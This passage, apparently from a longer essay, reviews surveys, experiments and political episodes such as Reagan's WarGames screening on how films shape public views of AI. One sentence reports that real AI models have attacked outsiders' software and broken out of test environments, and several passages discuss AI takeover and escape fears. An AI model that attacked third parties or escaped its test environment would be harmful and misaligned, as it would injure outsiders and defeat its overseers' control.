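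The influence of films is hard to separate from that of news stories because journalists borrow from films. A reader who has never seen *The Terminator* may still learn to connect AI with a metal skeleton from the picture above an article. A survey that compares viewers with non-viewers would count this reader as unexposed, even though the film had influenced them.

### Which dangers people name

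If people's worries about AI came mainly from films, AI takeover should rank near the top. Its rank depends on how researchers ask about those worries.

| Survey | Question | Takeover | Jobs | Surveillance or privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nader and colleagues, United States, 2020 | What can AI do? (from a list) | 19% | 51% | 44% |
| Brewer and colleagues, United States, 2020 | What comes to mind first? (own words) | 3% | 2% | 2% |
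| Kelley and colleagues, eight countries, 2019 | What will AI lead to? (separate questions) | Not asked | 53% | 52% |

When respondents chose from a list, they picked job losses nearly three times as often as AI takeover. Losing a job isn't one of Hammele's three plots, so films are unlikely to be the main source of that worry. But when people answered in their own words, they mentioned takeover or the end of the world slightly more often than jobs and surveillance. A film plot may come to mind easily without being what people consider most likely. A pollster who only asks for people's first thought could therefore make the public look more influenced by films than it is.

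Kelley and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, surveyed 10,005 people online in July 2019, and 40% said they had learned about AI from films or television shows. Almost as many people named these as named television reports (42%) or social media (45%). One American respondent complained that in science fiction "It ALWAYS ends badly". An Australian thought AI could be something amazing or the beginning of the end, as in *The Terminator*.

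The same survey asked what feelings AI brought to mind. In the United States, 30% of people expressed worry, compared with 31% in both France and Australia, 14% in South Korea and 9% in India. These figures may slightly understate fears that came from films, because the researchers classed the words "Skynet" and "Terminator" as "futuristic" rather than as worry.

National differences could have many causes besides national stories. South Korea has more industrial robots per worker than any other country, and its respondents often mentioned home automation and AI assistants. Indian respondents were younger, and Indians in online surveys are known to give answers they think others will approve of. The survey didn't include Japan, so it can't show whether growing up with Doraemon makes people less afraid.

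A British survey, *Scary Robots*, asked about eight common ideas of what AI might bring, and Kelley and colleagues report that most of them caused more concern than excitement. So people can find an idea worrying when someone describes it, even if they wouldn't have named it themselves.

### From films to everyday use

Most of the people surveyed in 2019 and 2020 had never talked to a capable AI system. Only 13% of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they had learned about AI by using products that contain it. More than a billion people now use AI, so the surveys are a poor guide to what the public fears in 2026.

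Nader and colleagues note that fiction influences beliefs most when people have few other sources of information. Someone who uses a chatbot every day can compare it with the computers in films and notice that it has no body, makes odd mistakes and rewrites letters when asked. Nader and colleagues suggest that this familiarity makes AI less mysterious, since the groups in their survey that used AI more were also more optimistic. But those groups were also younger and more educated, and using AI may create other worries. A translator who sees a chatbot do a day's work in a minute, for example, may fear losing work without having seen any films about AI.

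Everyday use is less help in judging the risk of a takeover, because nobody has used a machine that is far more intelligent than people. People thinking about a takeover still have little experience to draw on besides what they have seen in films, but they have more relevant news than they had in 2020. Real AI models have now attacked outsiders' software and broken out of test environments, so a survey would have to ask whether a person who says in 2026 that AI might escape human control is thinking of a news report, *The Terminator* or both.

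## What experiments and political episodes show about AI stories

Researchers can't randomly assign people to grow up with science fiction, but they can control what people see or read just before answering questions about AI. The experiments below used a film, a short story, photographs or a single phrase, and found only small or inconsistent effects on opinion. Average effects can miss a story's influence on one powerful person, which could matter more than slight worry among many viewers. Ronald Reagan and Joe Biden each watched a film about a dangerous computer in the months before signing a policy on computers.

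### Borrowed memories of killer robots

In *Synthetic Experiences* (2017), the political scientists Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave argue that scholars of international relations exaggerate the influence of academic writing and overlook that of popular culture, on leaders as well as on the public. In their theory, fiction gives people "synthetic experience", which trains them to think in certain ways, somewhat as real events do. People making political arguments can then draw on that training. For example, millions of people have watched a war against machines, though nobody has lived through one. When they hear "killer robots", they may already have a picture of the machines and a feeling about them, so the speaker doesn't have to supply either.

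Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter of the University of Massachusetts Amherst tested this idea on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them killer robots. Supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using films to frighten people.

In their summary for the political science site Good Authority, Young and Carpenter say they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which hit films and television shows they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. Half the sample answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons, and half afterwards. Young and Carpenter also varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots".

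The wording made no significant difference to people's opinions, and neither did the order of the questions in the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more, and answering the film questions first strengthened opposition only among the most devoted fans.

Young and Carpenter didn't randomise how many films people had seen, so the difference between fans and everyone else could be a selection effect. The effect of question order among fans is better evidence, because fans were randomly assigned to get the reminder or not. The theory also predicts this effect, since a reminder can only work on people who have films to remember.

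The sample was small for this purpose. With 500 people in each half, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of

*d* = √(16 / 500) ≈ 0.18

If a tenth of the sample were heavy viewers, each half would include only 50 of them, and the same formula gives 0.57. A reminder that moved heavy viewers by 0.57 would move the whole sample by only about 0.06, so the two results don't conflict. But small subgroups also produce flukes, so the finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

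An earlier survey supports the result on wording. In May 2013 Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans about either a campaign to "stop killer robots" or one to ban "fully autonomous weapons", and their answers didn't depend on the name. She concluded that people fear the weapons themselves and that campaigners channel this fear rather than create it. She did think the phrase "killer robots" affected how much the press covered the campaign.

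When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical reasons for not leaving decisions about killing to machines. This is weaker evidence against fiction's influence than it looks, because readers can absorb an idea from a story without remembering where they got it.

### Pictures of Skynet

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested the kind of picture that newspapers put above articles about AI. Their experiment was part of the March 2020 survey of 1,936 American adults in which few people mentioned the Terminator unprompted.

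Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some also read a sentence about how AI could improve lives, others a sentence warning that it "could spell the end of humanity", and others both. Separately, people saw no picture, two virtual assistants (Alexa and Siri), two friendly real robots, or two film villains (a Terminator with the Skynet logo, and Ultron from the *Avengers* films).

On a scale from 0 to 4, support for AI averaged 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence, 2.41 among those who read the warning, and 2.50 among those who read neither. Only the difference between the first two groups was statistically significant. The pictures had no clear effect on their own.

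Pictures and text did have a small effect in combination. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains with the warning, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw Alexa and Siri with the hopeful sentence. That gap of about half a point exaggerates the effect, because it compares the two most extreme of 16 groups. Each group had about 120 people, and their answers had a standard deviation of about 0.9. Even if neither text nor pictures did anything, the highest and lowest groups would typically differ by

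3.5 × 0.9 / √120 ≈ 0.29

where 3.5 is the usual distance, in standard errors, between the highest and lowest of 16 random averages.

Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people may have needed the text to know what to conclude from the pictures. If so, a picture of the Terminator above an article about AI danger might make the article slightly more persuasive, while the same picture in a film advertisement might not affect opinions about AI. The experiment measured support for AI immediately after one brief exposure and included no stories.

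### A friendly robot on film

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two 2012 films in full. *Robot & Frank* is about an ageing jewel thief who befriends the robot that looks after him, and *Safety Not Guaranteed* is about a man who says he has built a time machine. The students found the films equally absorbing. Afterwards they answered questions about humanlike robots that care for elderly people.

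| Effect of *Robot & Frank* (points on a five-point scale) | Right after the film | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Having a clear idea of what such robots do | +1.00 | +0.97 |
| Willingness to use one | +0.16 | +0.12 |

The first effect is large and hardly faded. The second could easily be due to chance, and the margin of error on the immediate result runs from about −0.3 to 0.7.

Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect route. Students with a clearer idea of the robots felt more comfortable with them, and those who felt more comfortable were more willing to use one. They estimate that this route raised willingness by 0.30 points. But the total effect was only 0.16, of which the analysis attributes 0.03 to the film directly, so the remaining routes must have lowered willingness by

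0.16 − 0.03 − 0.30 = −0.17

Appel and colleagues acknowledge that understanding a technology better can also make people like it less. The indirect route is less certain than the effect on clarity because they assigned the films at random but not the students' comfort with robots.

Similarly, a film about an AI takeover might give viewers a much clearer idea of how a machine could escape its makers without making them more likely to believe that one will.

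Appel and colleagues describe two other relevant experiments. In 2015 Martina Mara and Markus Appel had people read about a robot in either a short story or a leaflet. Those who read the story found the robot less eerie, apparently because it seemed more human. In 2014 David Rapp and colleagues placed claims, some of them false, in fantastic and ordinary settings. Readers used claims from both settings to answer questions about the real world, but relied less on those from fantastic settings. People may therefore discount a story about superintelligence more than one about a murder at a mall, though not completely.

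None of the participants in these experiments watched a film about an AI takeover and then said how likely they thought a takeover was. Experiments of any kind on fiction and attitudes to AI are rare, as Pintér found in a review.

### An evening at Harvard

A survey at a public lecture did ask about extinction, though the speaker presented arguments rather than a story. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, drawing partly on objections collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions at the end.

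*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on 89 of the roughly 180 people at the event, who answered the same questions before and after it. One question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but respondents chose from seven ranges, so the median could only move in jumps. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents didn't change their answer.

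| How much people had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, plausibly because they had the most to learn. But the study had no control group. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had just spent an hour with a speaker who plainly hoped they would, or because answering a question twice made them think harder about it. Kestin, the event's moderator, and Soares, its speaker, acknowledge the social pressure and note that anonymous answers reduce it only somewhat.

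The audience was also unusual. Its median estimate before the talk was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in response to a similar question in 2023, though the researchers weren't asked to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded.

Organisers of such talks could get better evidence by randomly choosing half the audience to answer beforehand and the other half to answer afterwards. Nobody would see the questions twice, although people might still want to please the speaker. If estimates have a standard deviation of 30 points, a 6-point change is an effect size (*d*) of 0.2, and detecting it would take about 400 people in each half. Organisers would need to combine results from several talks, perhaps across a book tour, to reach that number.

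### Reagan and *WarGames*

In the film *WarGames*, a teenager looking for computer games breaks into a military computer and starts a simulated nuclear war. The machine, which controls real missiles, keeps trying to win. The film came out on June 3, 1983, and the White House's *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983) records that Reagan was at Camp David that day. He watched the film there over the weekend.

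According to Kaplan (2016) in the *New York Times*, Reagan recounted the plot at a White House meeting a few days later (June 8, according to MEL Magazine) and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could really break into the government's most sensitive computers. Vessey returned a week later and told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". Officials then exchanged memos and studies for more than a year, and in September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on computer security, NSDD-145.

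New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls this one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy. It takes the exchange with Vessey from a book by Kaplan, so it doesn't independently confirm Kaplan's account. Still, the story is more persuasive than most others like it, because Reagan himself brought up the film and his question led to the studies.

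Much of the government's work on computer security was already under way. The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), continued programmes begun under an earlier presidential directive. It justified the policy on the grounds that foreign nations already made extensive use of technology for intercepting electronic communications, and that terrorists and criminals could use it too. Warner (2015) starts his history, *Notes on the Evolution of Computer Security Policy in the US Government*, in 1965 and counts the government and the military among the first to warn of such dangers. Vessey could hardly have given so definite an answer within a week if nobody in the Pentagon had studied the problem.

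Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, who wrote *WarGames*, had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation who had warned about computer break-ins since 1967. So President Reagan seems to have learned of an expert's concern through the film, when he might otherwise have heard about it later, or from a report he had less reason to remember.

Reagan was also selective in what he took from the film. He asked about the break-in, and the directive covers break-ins and interception but not the plot's other danger, a machine in charge of nuclear weapons. According to an account in The Washington Times (2018) by someone who watched films with him, the film reinforced his opposition to nuclear weapons but didn't cause it.

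Reagan watched many films. The Reagan Library lists 19 between July 16 and December 11, 1982, including *Rocky III* and *Gregory's Girl*, and nobody credits most of them with influencing policy. A president who watches that many will sometimes see one about a subject officials are already working on. Reagan's question to Vessey makes coincidence an unlikely explanation here, but the possibility is a reason to be careful with less documented cases.

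The government would probably still have issued a policy on computer security without the film, since the programmes and the threat both existed, but the policy might have come later and with less presidential interest. The directive Reagan signed gave the National Security Agency a leading role in protecting government computers, but some of it didn't last long. In 1987 Congress passed a law that put a civilian agency in charge of standards for unclassified federal systems.

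### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

In 2023 President Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. Its villain is an AI called the Entity, which tricks a submarine's crew into sinking their own vessel and later corrupts digital information around the world. On October 30 that year, Biden signed an executive order on AI. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, who had watched the film with him, told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, the film would have given him plenty more to worry about.

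Reed's "if" matters because, by his own account, Biden had other reasons for concern. Biden had seen AI-made pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard how well software could imitate a person's voice. The film could also hardly have started the administration's work on AI. The White House had published a blueprint for protecting people's rights from AI in October 2022, and its officials met the heads of leading AI companies in May 2023. On July 21, nine days after the film opened in American cinemas, seven companies agreed to voluntary safety commitments, and the White House announced that it was already developing an executive order.

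The film could have made Biden more impatient to finish the order, or more interested in the parts about dangerous models. The order required companies to tell the government about safety tests of their most powerful systems. But it also covered fraud, discrimination, jobs and the labelling of AI-made content, and officials had reasons to include all of these without having seen the film. Drafts from before and after the screening might show whether anything changed, but Reed's remark can't. The White House also had an obvious reason to mention a Tom Cruise film when presenting a technical order to the public. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

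### *Slaughterbots*

The Future of Life Institute and the computer scientist Stuart Russell made the short film *Slaughterbots* to influence policy, and released it in November 2017. In it, the head of a company shows an admiring audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of the drones to kill politicians and students. At the end, Russell appears as himself and argues for a ban.

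Campaigners showed the film in Geneva at the first meeting of a United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had begun in 2013, governments had held informal talks since 2014, and they had agreed in 2016 to set up the group, so the film did not bring about the meeting. The talks continued for years afterwards without producing a treaty.

The film drew millions of views online. Ipsos surveys found that 56% of people across 23 countries already opposed autonomous weapons in early 2017, before the film came out, and that 61% across 26 countries did in late 2018. The film may have contributed to this rise, but so may the change in the countries surveyed, or the news in 2018 that Google employees were protesting against their company's work on military AI.

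*Slaughterbots* contains no humanoid robots and no machine with a will of its own, so it avoids most of what campaigners dislike about *The Terminator*. It also makes specific claims that critics can check. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, argued that governments wouldn't mass-produce such drones for killing civilians and that people would find defences, some as simple as netting. Russell and his colleagues replied that defences would be far from reliable and that weapons made for armies tend to spread. Both armies in Ukraine have since hung nets over roads, which supports Scharre's point about defences, but small drones, mostly flown by human pilots, have still killed many people there.

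### Whether to use the Terminator

People on several sides of the AI debate object to film images of AI, for different reasons. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute told Scientific American that people picture a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", but that real systems have no malevolence. She hopes storytelling can steer people towards a future in which they would be excited to live alongside AI. Her institute has released frightening fiction itself, in *Slaughterbots*, and has also supported hopeful stories through a competition in which teams imagine futures where AI helps to share out goods fairly or keep the peace.

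Opponents of strict AI laws argue that decades of films about murderous computers have taught audiences to see AI as a menace, and that lawmakers should correct for this before they impose a pause or a licensing system. They add that a pause may be hard to lift, because people tend to stick with whatever arrangement is in place, and that licences could slow innovation.

Those last two arguments deserve an answer regardless of which films people have seen. The claim about films is weaker. Surveys show little sign that science fiction viewers are more hostile to AI in general, and in the experiments above, neither a picture of Skynet nor the words "killer robots" changed Americans' views on average. If legislators should allow for the influence of *The Terminator* on people's fears about AI, they should also allow for the influence of *Star Trek* on their hopes.

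Others defend the familiar images. The Conversation's *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact* draws its lesson from the Terminator's killer robots, and campaigners against autonomous weapons have treated films as useful to their cause. Carpenter, who interviewed leading campaigners for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), cites a post by the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". A familiar image needs less explanation and can get a technical subject into a newspaper.

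A picture that attracts readers can still leave them with the wrong idea of the danger. Someone drawn to an article by a picture of a metal skeleton may read on and learn that the worry is about software pursuing a badly chosen goal, or may look at the skeleton and move on. Bingaman and colleagues' results suggest that the accompanying words matter at least as much as the picture. Most newspaper readers have only the article to check the picture against, whereas Reagan could ask a general whether the film could really happen.
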